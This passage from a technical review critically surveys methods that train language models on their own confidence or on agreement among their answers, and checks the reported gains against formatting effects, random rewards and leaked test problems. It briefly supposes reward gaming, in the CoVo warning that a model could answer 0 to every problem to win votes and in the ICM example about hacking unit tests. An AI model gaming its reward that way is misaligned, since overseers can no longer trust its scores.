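| MATH500 (competition problems) | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
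| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 23.6 | 34.1 | 41.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 37.7 | 40.3 | 37.9 |

The abstract of the published version states that Intuitor "matches GRPO's performance on mathematical benchmarks", but the paper's discussion describes it as slightly worse overall. On both maths benchmarks, rewarding the 3B model for self-certainty produced about three-quarters of the gain from using gold answers. The shortfall on MATH500 is 12 problems out of 500, which chance could easily produce. On GSM8K it is about 45 out of 1,319, which is harder to attribute to chance. It would be fairer to say that Intuitor came close to GRPO's performance in these runs.

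With larger models, self-certainty does match gold answers as a reward. Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.0% on MATH500 with either reward, and on GSM8K it scored 87.3% with self-certainty and 82.9% with gold answers. Qwen2.5-14B did slightly better with self-certainty on both benchmarks. But Zhao and colleagues first had to change the training setup, because the 7B model would solve a problem and then start on an unrelated one. They shortened the prompt, cut the learning rate and raised the number of solutions per problem to sixteen.

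The claim of better generalisation to code is weaker than the table suggests. The 3B model's 15.3% on LiveCodeBench depends on the KL penalty. It scored 8.1% without the penalty and 9.0% with a very small one, both below the untrained model's score. The advantage over gold answers also disappears in larger models. The 7B model scored 19.0% with self-certainty and 20.0% with gold answers, and the 14B model scored 30.0% and 29.6% respectively.

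Most of the gain in mathematics comes very early. After only ten updates, the 3B model trained on self-certainty scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, slightly above its final scores. The model trained on gold answers scored 75.8% and 59.6% at that point, but kept improving. Zhao and colleagues take the early lead as a sign that confidence is a rich learning signal. It could equally mean that the model learned something easy and could learn little more from self-certainty afterwards. A further experiment fits both explanations. One pass through the data with self-certainty followed by one with gold answers gave 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% for two passes with gold answers. Self-certainty therefore seems to be useful preparation for training on gold answers, whatever the model learns from it.

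### Rewarding low entropy

Other groups reward low entropy directly. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of lowering it. EM-FT adjusts the model's parameters to reduce entropy on its own unlabelled responses. EM-RL uses reinforcement learning with negative entropy as the only reward. EM-INF sharpens the model's token scores while it writes, without changing any parameters.

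A 7B Qwen model trained with EM-RL did as well as or better than versions trained on 60,000 labelled examples with GRPO or the related algorithm RLOO. With EM-INF, a 32B Qwen model matched or beat GPT-4o on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming. EM-INF doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model cannot have learned anything from it. At least some of the benefit of low entropy must therefore come from choosing likelier tokens, which a developer can do without training.

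Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose RENT in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*. RENT uses the token-level entropy reward in GRPO. They trained six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families on GSM8K, MATH500, two sets of American school competition problems (AMC and AIME 2024) and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH500 and from 11.0% to 27.0% on AIME. They also found, in line with Du and colleagues' results, that confidence tracks accuracy best in the last few tokens of a response and hardly at all in the early ones.

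Except on GSM8K, each model trained on the same problems it was then tested on, without seeing the answers. This is reasonable for someone with a fixed set of problems to solve, but it does not show that the model would do better on new ones.

The groups that proposed RENT and Intuitor each found their own method better, but they used different models and data, so neither comparison settles which reward works better. Prabhudesai and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and report an average of 57.7% for RENT and 55.5% for Intuitor. Most of that difference comes from AIME, which has 30 problems. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with both rewards and found that the two models reached a similar peak, but only the one trained on entropy declined steadily afterward.

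### Answers in the expected form

A benchmark score depends on whether the answer is right and whether the grading program can find it. On MATH500, for instance, the final answer has to be inside a box. A model that solves the problem but omits the box, or keeps writing until it reaches the length limit, gets no credit.

Zhang and colleagues separated the two kinds of failure. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, the model in Zhao and colleagues' main experiment, on internal feedback and sorted its answers to MATH500 by correctness and by format:

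| Updates | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

Over the first 20 updates, the number of answers that would earn credit rose by 28 while the number of right answers fell by two, so the whole improvement came from formatting. (The paper gives a total of 235 right answers at step 40, but that is the sum of its wrong ones.) The result shows that a model's score can rise by more than five points, close to the 6.8 that Zhao and colleagues report for the same model, without any improvement in reasoning. It covers only one model on one benchmark, and it does not show that internal feedback never improves reasoning.

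Formatting also makes the smallest model's gains hard to interpret. Rewarding self-certainty raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on GSM8K from 0.2% to 71.1%, almost as much as training with gold answers did, but Zhao and colleagues themselves attribute part of this gain to the model learning to follow instructions.

The scores of their larger models before training support the same conclusion. The 3B model scored 67.3% on GSM8K, the 7B model 55.3% and the newer Qwen3-14B 48.0%. Larger and newer models are unlikely to be worse at grade-school arithmetic, so the lower scores probably reflect how badly base models perform with a chat-style prompt, and much of the later gain is probably recovery from that handicap.

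Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found the same problem in most of the seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers they examined, three of which were on confidence rewards. The reported starting scores were much lower than those from Qwen's own releases and from standardised evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the untrained model when the untrained model was evaluated properly. Better prompts, recommended sampling settings and a better program for extracting answers would have raised scores in those cases as much as the training did. Chandak and colleagues concede that the comparison is not fully fair, because some of the official scores came from prompts that included worked examples, but they argue that a method that improves reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt.

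To test whether RENT only teaches formatting, Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained each model separately with a reward for correct formatting alone. RENT beat this format reward in 25 of 30 model-benchmark pairs. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 76.2% to 77.4% with the format reward and to 82.3% with RENT, so formatting explains only a small part of that gain. However, three of the five exceptions were on GSM8K, the only benchmark where they trained and tested on different problems. The evidence that RENT teaches more than formatting therefore comes mainly from problems the model had trained on.

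Some of their starting scores are also suspiciously low. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing should give 25%. Training took Mistral-7B from 17.9%, which is below chance, to 26.7%, just above it.

Studies also conflict on whether internal feedback helps instruction-tuned models, which already format their answers well. Zhang and colleagues found that it barely did, which they attribute to the models' low entropy at the start of training. To test this, they averaged the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Blends with up to 15% of the instruction-tuned model improved with training, while a blend with 20% showed little or no gain. But adding more of the instruction-tuned model also improves formatting, so either low entropy or already good formatting could explain the result. Prabhudesai and colleagues did get gains from instruction-tuned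 models, perhaps because they let the models practise on the test problems.

### Gains from random rewards

If a meaningless reward also raises a model's score, a gain from rewarding confidence is weak evidence that confidence carries information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with increasingly bad rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 percentage points, rewarding any answer in a box added 13.8, rewarding matches to a wrong answer added 24.1, and rewarding each response by coin flip added 21.4.

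Random rewards should have no effect on average, because a token is as likely to receive a positive advantage as a negative one. In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. GRPO stops raising a token's probability once it exceeds its earlier value by a set margin, often 20%, although a negative advantage can still lower it. For a token that starts at a probability of 0.9, that limit would be 1.08, and since no probability can exceed 1, clipping never stops its increase. Over many updates, random rewards therefore favour what the model already tends to write.

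In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such tendency is to reason by writing Python code, even though nothing runs the code. The model did this in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. If both accuracies had stayed the same, a rise from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points, and even a rise to 100% would have added only 11.5. By this rough estimate, the shift towards code can explain at most about half of the 21.4-point gain.

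Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* investigates why a smaller Qwen maths model gains about 25 points on MATH500 from a training term that rewards higher entropy, with no reward for answers. Making that model less confident works about as well as the methods that make it more confident. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards more than once and found that GRPO improved it with one random seed and made it worse with another, so a single run is poor evidence for any reward.

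In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score from 53.0% to 78.8% in ten training steps by directly lowering the model's entropy on one problem about wind pressure on a sail. One problem cannot teach a model competition mathematics, and the paper describes the method as shaping the distribution of outputs rather than as learning. Choosing the problem required an answer key, because the researchers wanted one that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The paper also reports peak scores, although average scores differed by as much as a factor of two between random seeds.

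Supporters of confidence rewards can answer that random rewards do worse in direct comparisons. When Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B random rewards in their own set-up, its performance collapsed. In Prabhudesai and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 50.2% across the five benchmarks before training, 52.8% with either random rewards or the format reward, and 57.7% with RENT. Random rewards therefore achieved about a third of RENT's gain on this model, and the remaining five points are among the better evidence that confidence itself helps.

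### Leaked test problems

Qwen models may also have seen the test problems before. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and correctly answered 53.6% of them despite the missing text. Qwen2.5-7B, which Zhao and colleagues also trained, reproduced 21.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 3.8%. On LiveMathBench, which appeared after the Qwen models, all three reproduced none.

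Wu and colleagues then generated long arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards brought steady improvement, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly destroyed the model's ability. They conclude that random rewards work on MATH500 by prompting the model to recall memorised answers. But their test changed the task as well as removing the leak. Habits that help with competition problems, such as setting out the solution as a program, may not help much in evaluating one long expression. They also didn't test confidence rewards, so their results apply to those only by analogy.

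*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies particular layers in a Qwen model where, it argues, training on spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. But it treats every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes part of what it sets out to show.

Results from other models suggest that memorisation is not the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that spurious rewards also improved Llama models. It finds that clipping provides almost no learning signal but lowers entropy, and that lower entropy alone is not enough to improve a model. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards helped Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle, although the model almost never reasoned in code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen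 Institute for AI, with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results depended heavily on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the string. The instruction seems to prompt useful behaviour that random updates can then strengthen, even when there is no problem to solve and so no answer to remember.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and concludes that it is still open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. It finds agreement on one practical point, that almost any reward can look useful when the benchmark is older than the model.

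### Beyond Qwen

Shao and colleagues advise researchers to test new rewards on model families other than Qwen, because spurious rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo in their experiments. They list RENT among the work that relies on Qwen models, which is a little unfair, since Prabhudesai and colleagues also report gains for Llama and Mistral. RENT raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MATH500 from 49.6% to 54.8%, while the format reward raised it to 53.3%. Gao, Chen and colleagues had less success with the base version of that model, whose average score rose only from 23.6% to 24.3%.

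Zhao and colleagues ran Intuitor on two models from other families. Both had already learned to follow instructions:

| Model | Benchmark | Before training | Gold answers | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | GSM8K | 68.8 | 71.4 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH500 | 43.6 | 49.4 | 47.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | GSM8K | 69.1 | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | MATH500 | 30.2 | 37.4 | 37.2 |

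These gains are smaller than those on Qwen but easier to trust. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the same OLMo model stayed roughly flat under spurious rewards and improved significantly only with gold answers, so an arbitrary reward probably would not have produced its seven-point gain from self-certainty. Zhao and colleagues also argue that OLMo's public training data resolve the concern about leaked problems, but public data only let researchers check for a leak. Intuitor clearly failed on one model outside Qwen, the base version of Llama-3.2-3B. It started near zero on MATH and stayed there, probably because it could not handle the chat format, and self-certainty can strengthen a useful behavior only if the model already shows it some of the time.

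*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports a later version of the single-problem experiment, which provides the strongest evidence against the contamination explanation. The researchers trained a 7B model from scratch on data from which they had strictly removed test problems. Lowering the model's entropy on one unlabelled problem still brought substantial gains in mathematics, logic and code. Leaked answers cannot explain those gains, but better formatting might. Sorting the answers of this model and of OLMo by correctness and format, as Zhang and colleagues did for Qwen2.5-3B, would show how many more problems the two models actually solve after training.

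## Rewarding agreement among a model's own answers

Another common kind of internal feedback is based on comparing the final answers of several rollouts, not on token probabilities. If a model attempts a problem many times and 42 is its most frequent answer, a *majority-vote reward* gives 1 to every rollout that ends in 42 and 0 to the rest.

Agreement and confidence often coincide, but not always. Suppose a model answers a question eight times. Six rollouts reach 12 by different routes, with many uncertain word choices. The other two reach 15 by reproducing the solution to a similar, familiar problem, with nearly every token above a probability of 0.95. A majority vote rewards the six, while length-normalised log-probability favours the two.

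*Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes COMPASS, a method that measures this conflict. It divides the highest confidence among rollouts with the winning answer by the highest confidence in the whole group, then multiplies the reward for the winning answer by that ratio. The ratio falls below 1 when the most confident rollout disagrees with the winner. Under GRPO this scaling would do nothing by itself, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. But COMPASS also adds a reward for decisive token choices, and that reward counts for more when the ratio is low.

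### When a vote helps

Suppose a question has one right answer and one plausible wrong one, and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. If five votes are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{5-k} \approx 0.68.$$

If a model is right 60% of the time and its answers are independent, a majority of five is right about 68% of the time and a majority of 65 about 95%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to about 32% and 5%. Voting therefore amplifies whichever answer the model already favours. The right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong ones are scattered, so a model that is right 30% of the time can still produce the correct winner if its errors are spread over dozens of different answers.

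A model's rollouts for one prompt are independent draws, but a model that misunderstands a question is likely to do so repeatedly. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, where all its errors are the same wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 60%. A majority vote over five answers is right 99% of the time on the easier half but only 16% on the harder half, so its average accuracy is 58%, worse than that of a single answer. With more votes, the average approaches 50%.

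*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes errors where the model's most likely answer is wrong from errors caused by chance in a small sample. More rollouts fix only the chance errors. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training can make a shared mistake more common, because a popular wrong answer is rewarded and so gains a larger share of the next vote. It proposes checking answers with a tool, which brings in evidence from outside the model.

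### Training on the majority answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, train a model on a benchmark's own test questions without showing it the answers. One update of their method, test-time reinforcement learning, has four steps:

1. The policy writes 64 solutions to each question.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the label.
3. Each solution receives 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.
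4. GRPO updates the policy using 32 of the 64 solutions.

The updated policy votes again when the question next comes up, so the label can change. Zuo and colleagues trained separately on each benchmark. These are some of their results, in per cent, before and after training:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
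| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains on GPQA are much smaller. Its questions have four options, so wrong answers cannot be spread across as many different values as in mathematics. The questions also depend more on knowledge, which voting does not add.

As with confidence rewards, some of the improvement in mathematics probably comes from learning to present an answer properly. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored lower on the easiest level of MATH-500 (25.9%) than on the middle level (36.3%), and its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, it scored 71.2% on them with an average of 624 tokens. Voting discourages rambling because a rollout without an answer cannot match the majority answer.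 The gain was 16.8 points on the hardest level, compared with 45.4 on the easiest. Zuo and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's lack of relevant prior knowledge.

They also found that a single answer from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right more often than a majority vote of 64 answers from the untrained model, so training had done more than teach the model to repeat its original votes. They attribute this to the repeated relabelling and to the fact that a wrong label can still correctly penalise other wrong answers. On MATH-500, training with the true answers improved accuracy only slightly more than TTRL did.

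Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, use the same reward but mostly keep the training and test questions separate. Their method, Self-Rewarded Training, samples 32 solutions to each of 16 problems per update. Their code ignores solutions without a readable answer when counting votes, then updates the policy with RLOO. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and measured its average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

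When trained on 12,000 problems from MATH or 919 older AIME problems, a model rewarded for agreement among its own answers reached essentially the same peak accuracy as a model trained with true answers. On the 17,398 harder problems in the DAPO collection, it reached about 75% of the final performance achieved with true answers, and then its accuracy collapsed.

Two variations help explain these results. In one, the labels came from a single round of voting by the untrained model and stayed fixed. This worked about as well as relabelling and was more stable, which casts doubt on the idea that most of the gain comes from labels improving during training. In the other, Shafayat and colleagues kept only the third of the DAPO problems on which the untrained model's answers agreed most. Training on that third worked as well as training on the whole collection with true answers, so avoiding doubtful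 votes may be more useful than having more problems.

They also tried training on the test questions, as Zuo and colleagues did. Voting after training was only modestly more accurate than voting with the untrained model. Someone with a fixed set of questions could therefore get much of the benefit without training, by sampling many answers and taking a vote. Training does make a single answer more reliable, which saves computation later.

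### Partial credit and reasoning steps

A majority vote treats the second most common answer the same as one that appeared only once. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this discards useful information, especially on complex problems where the right answer may not be the most common.

EMPO, the method Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, gives partial credit instead. It puts answers with the same meaning into one cluster and rewards each rollout by its cluster's share of the group:

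$$r_i = \frac{|c_i|}{G}$$

where $|c_i|$ is the number of rollouts in the cluster of rollout $i$ and $G$ is the size of the group. This pushes down *semantic entropy*, the entropy of the distribution over meanings rather than tokens.

Suppose eight rollouts form clusters of four, three and one. Majority voting gives answers in the largest cluster an advantage of 1 and the rest −1. EMPO gives the clusters rewards of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, which GRPO turns into advantages of 0.77, −0.26 and −2.32. EMPO therefore penalizes the second-largest cluster less but a lone answer more, which is a drawback when the lone answer is right. It also skips questions with very high semantic entropy, where the signal is unreliable, and those with very low semantic entropy, where the model's answers already nearly all agree.

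EMPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on five maths benchmarks from 30.7% to 48.1%, slightly above the 46.8% that GRPO reached with gold answers. These gains are not directly comparable with TTRL's, because the untrained model scored 64.8% on MATH in the EMPO tests, 18 points higher than on MATH-500 in the TTRL experiments.

Outside mathematics, training Qwen2.5-7B with EMPO on 18,000 questions from many subjects raised its MMLU-Pro score from 32.1% to 50.1%. Training with gold answers raised it to 54.5%. Without either kind of training, the model scored 46.8% when its prompt included five worked examples, so EMPO's advantage over this prompting was only about three points. The advantage was about seven points for Qwen2.5-14B.

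For these free-form questions, EMPO also needed a separate 1.5B model to check whether two answers meant the same thing. Zhang, Wu and colleagues point out that this model is never used to judge whether an answer is correct. But it is still an outside component, so this version of EMPO does not rely purely on internal feedback.

Voting also ignores how a model reached its answer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, warn that a model could satisfy a majority vote by answering 0 to every maths problem. Their method, CoVo, divides each solution into steps and checks which of the group's final answers the model finds most likely at each point. For a partial solution $s_i$ and a candidate answer $y$, the distance is

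$$d(s_i,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid s_i),$$

so a smaller distance means a likelier answer. *Consistency* is the fraction of points at which the solution's own final answer is the closest candidate. *Volatility* is the position of the last point at which another answer was closer, as a fraction of the solution's length. Suppose a solution has ten points, numbered 0 to 9, and its own answer is closest at all except points 2 and 4. Its consistency is 0.8 and its volatility is 0.4. On MATH and MMLU, correct solutions tended to settle on their final answer earlier and stay with it.

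CoVo then groups the solutions by final answer. For $n$ solutions with the same answer, the main reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\left\|\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Con}_i\,(\cos \text{Vol}_i,\ \sin \text{Vol}_i)\right\|.$$

Dividing by $n$ lets a less popular answer win if its reasoning is steadier. Volatility lowers the reward only when it differs between solutions in a group. If they all have the same volatility, the reward is their average consistency, whether that volatility is 0.1 or 0.9. CoVo also adds a bonus for less predictable steps, to keep the solutions varied.

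Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 47.0% on MATH-500 before training, 51.2% after training with CoVo, and 51.8% after training with GRPO on gold answers. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2% after training with CoVo, higher than it did after training with GRPO or RLOO on gold answers.

### Models that write their own questions

All these methods need a supply of questions. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, have a model write those too. They make two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers them, and train the copies in turn. To reward a question, the Solver answers it ten times. If a fraction $\hat{p}$ of its answers match the most common one, the question earns

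$$r_{\text{uncertainty}} = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

The Challenger earns the maximum reward of 1 for a question when five of the Solver's ten answers match, 0.4 when eight match and nothing when all ten match. A penalty for similar wording discourages repetitive questions. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver trains with a majority-vote reward on those where three to seven of its ten answers matched.

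Over three rounds, the average maths score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 42.6% to 49.1%. With questions from an untrained Challenger, it reached only 45.0%, so training the Challenger helped.

The Challenger's reward favours questions that divide the Solver, but the Solver's vote is least reliable on those questions. Huang and colleagues checked 200 questions from each round, treating GPT-4o's answers as correct. The accuracy of the Solver's labels fell from 79% to 69% and then to 63%. A fourth round of training lowered the Solver's maths score to 46.5%. A badly worded question can also receive the same reward as a difficult one if both produce the same split in the Solver's answers. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) makes a similar criticism about agents that use tools, arguing that the Solver's uncertainty does not show whether a question would teach it to use tools.

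Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CPMöbius*, reward the question writer for the solver's progress instead. Their Player trains on majority votes, while a Coach writes the questions. The Coach's reward for a question is

$$R_{\text{Coach}} = R_{\text{Player}} \times \Delta,$$

where $R_{\text{Player}}$ is the fraction of the Player's answers that match the majority and $\Delta$ is the change in its accuracy on a fixed set of problems after the update. If accuracy rises by two points, a question with 80% agreement earns 0.016 and one with 20% earns 0.004. If accuracy falls, the question with more agreement receives the larger penalty. All the questions in a batch share the same $\Delta$, so the Coach cannot tell which of them helped.

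Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's average score across six benchmarks rose from 35.8% to 40.7%, compared with 36.9% for R-Zero and 39.2% for RENT. Li and colleagues call the method "data-free", but measuring $\Delta$ requires gold answers, in this case to AMC problems, and they first trained the Coach on 4,000 outside examples. Without that initial training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved only from 23.3% to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for the full method.

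### Coherence across questions

Voting compares many answers to one question. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead look for labels that make sense together across many questions. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels claims as true or false and chooses between pairs of responses. It gives a labelled dataset $D$ the score

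$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus \{(x_i,y_i)\}\big) - I(D).$$

The sum measures how well a pretrained model predicts each label $y_i$ for input $x_i$ after seeing all the others. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same maths problem as correct. $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

One of their examples has four claims:

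1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

For the labels to be logically consistent, exactly one claim in each pair must be true, which leaves four possible labellings. Marking claims 2 and 3 true meets this requirement, but it is hard to predict one label from the other because they do not follow a single idea of harmlessness. Marking claims 2 and 4 true does follow a single idea, which fits what the model already understands by "harmless".

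Trying every combination of labels would take too long, so ICM searches step by step. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example and gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labels. It then repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. To help it escape poor early choices, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but it does this less often as the search goes on. In one test, starting with only wrong labels reduced accuracy moderately. Once the search ends, the model trains on the labels it found.

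With Llama 3.1 models, ICM came close to training on benchmark labels, in per cent:

| Task | Benchmark or human labels | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Judging GSM8K solutions | 78.1 | 77.0 |
| Judging TruthfulQA answers | 92.0 | 90.9 |
| Choosing the better response (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 68.0 |

Each human label for Alpaca came from one annotator, while each test label was the majority vote of four. People do poorly at guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. Human annotators were 60% accurate on this task, and ICM was about 80% accurate.

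Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. The comparison used scores from another reward model, so it does not directly show whether people would prefer the assistant's responses.

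ICM can find only concepts that already stand out to the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance. People still have to say what the labels should mean and check that the model has understood them, because a coherent labelling could follow a different concept, such as what people commonly believe instead of what is true. ICM also needs logical checks. Without them, the search on Alpaca almost always gave every example the same label, which is easy to predict but useless.

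*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for why coherence can help. It treats coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours across contexts, and argues that favouring likely combinations of behaviours limits overfitting because pretraining has taught the model which combinations are plausible. Coherence is therefore only as good a guide as the pretrained model. For this reason, the paper describes the full training process as semi-supervised, even though the search for coherent behaviours uses no labels.

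### Short answers, essays and programs

Voting requires a way to tell when two responses agree. This is simple for numbers and multiple-choice answers, but two essays almost never match. If all 64 essays differ, the program in the TTRL paper breaks the tie by choosing the first, which receives a reward of 1 regardless of its quality, while the rest receive 0. EMPO gives every essay the same reward of 1/64, which leaves GRPO with no training signal. Grouping essays by their main argument would produce larger clusters, but it would reward the most common argument rather than the best one, and a poorly written essay would earn as much as a good one in the same cluster.

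Programs with different code can do the same thing, so a model can vote on its programs' outputs for a set of inputs instead of on the code itself. Zhang, Wu and colleagues describe an earlier method that creates test cases this way. But the chosen inputs may miss important cases, and programs that share a bug will agree on a wrong output.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that R-Zero does not suit creative writing or dialogue, where no answer is unambiguously correct. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the Challenger and Solver. With ICM, the model picks the better of two responses, which takes one word, so there is no need to compare essays for agreement. Its labels can then train a reward model that scores whole responses.

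## Whether a model can learn anything from itself

Training on confidence or on agreement has raised scores in many of the experiments so far, sometimes by as much as training on gold answers. A sceptic can argue that, apart from tidier formatting, this should not happen:

1. Internal feedback depends only on the model's own probabilities or answers.
2. On each problem, it favours whatever the model already prefers.
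3. A preference that the model already has adds no information about which answer is correct.
4. So training on it can make a model more consistent, but cannot make it right where it was wrong.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, connect this objection to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that a model cannot create information by processing its own output. They accept this, but reply that a model may contain a good answer it seldom produces, and that getting the answer out takes computation but no new information.

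### Sharpening

Suppose a model begins its solution to a problem with step A 60% of the time and with step B 40% of the time. After A, it spreads its probability evenly over ten continuations, so each complete solution that starts with A has a probability of 0.06. After B, it continues the same way 90% of the time, which gives that solution a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every point, starts with A and produces a solution one-sixth as likely as the one that starts with B.

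Finding a model's most likely response is hard because it requires comparing whole responses, and there are too many of them. Huang, Block and colleagues show that the task is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known efficient method always works. The model can easily score a given response, though, by multiplying its token probabilities.

They define *sharpening* as any process that tilts a model towards responses with a higher self-reward, meaning a score of the model's certainty that needs no outside feedback. A fully sharpened model $\hat\pi$ gives the response with the highest score:

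$$\hat{\pi}(x) \approx \arg\max_{y}\; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x;\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The self-reward $r_{\text{self}}$ comes from the base model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ and stays fixed. The main analysis uses the sequence log-probability as this reward. Across six tasks and seven models, sampling 50 responses to each question and keeping the most probable one often gave better accuracy than greedy decoding. Fine-tuning some of the models on responses chosen this way also improved accuracy. A single response from the trained model can therefore provide some of the gain that previously required sampling 50.

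Premise 3 is too strong, because a model's preferences over whole responses can contain information that its ordinary output does not reflect. But sharpening improves accuracy only if the responses with the highest self-reward are also the better ones. If the most likely response to a question is wrong, sharpening makes the model give it more often. For Phi-3.5-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, correct solutions to MATH problems tended to be more likely than wrong ones. Good responses must also be common enough in the base model for sampling to find them.

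### How a majority answer takes over

He, Zuo and colleagues prove a version of this for majority voting. Their proof starts from the objective in which the policy earns its expected reward and pays $\beta$ times its KL divergence from a reference model. For a fixed reward, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective turns it into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest when the policy equals $\pi^*$.

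With a majority-vote reward, the formula multiplies the probability of every response that has the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ before rescaling, and leaves the others alone. If $p$ is the total probability of the majority answer before a round of training and $p'$ its probability afterwards, then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

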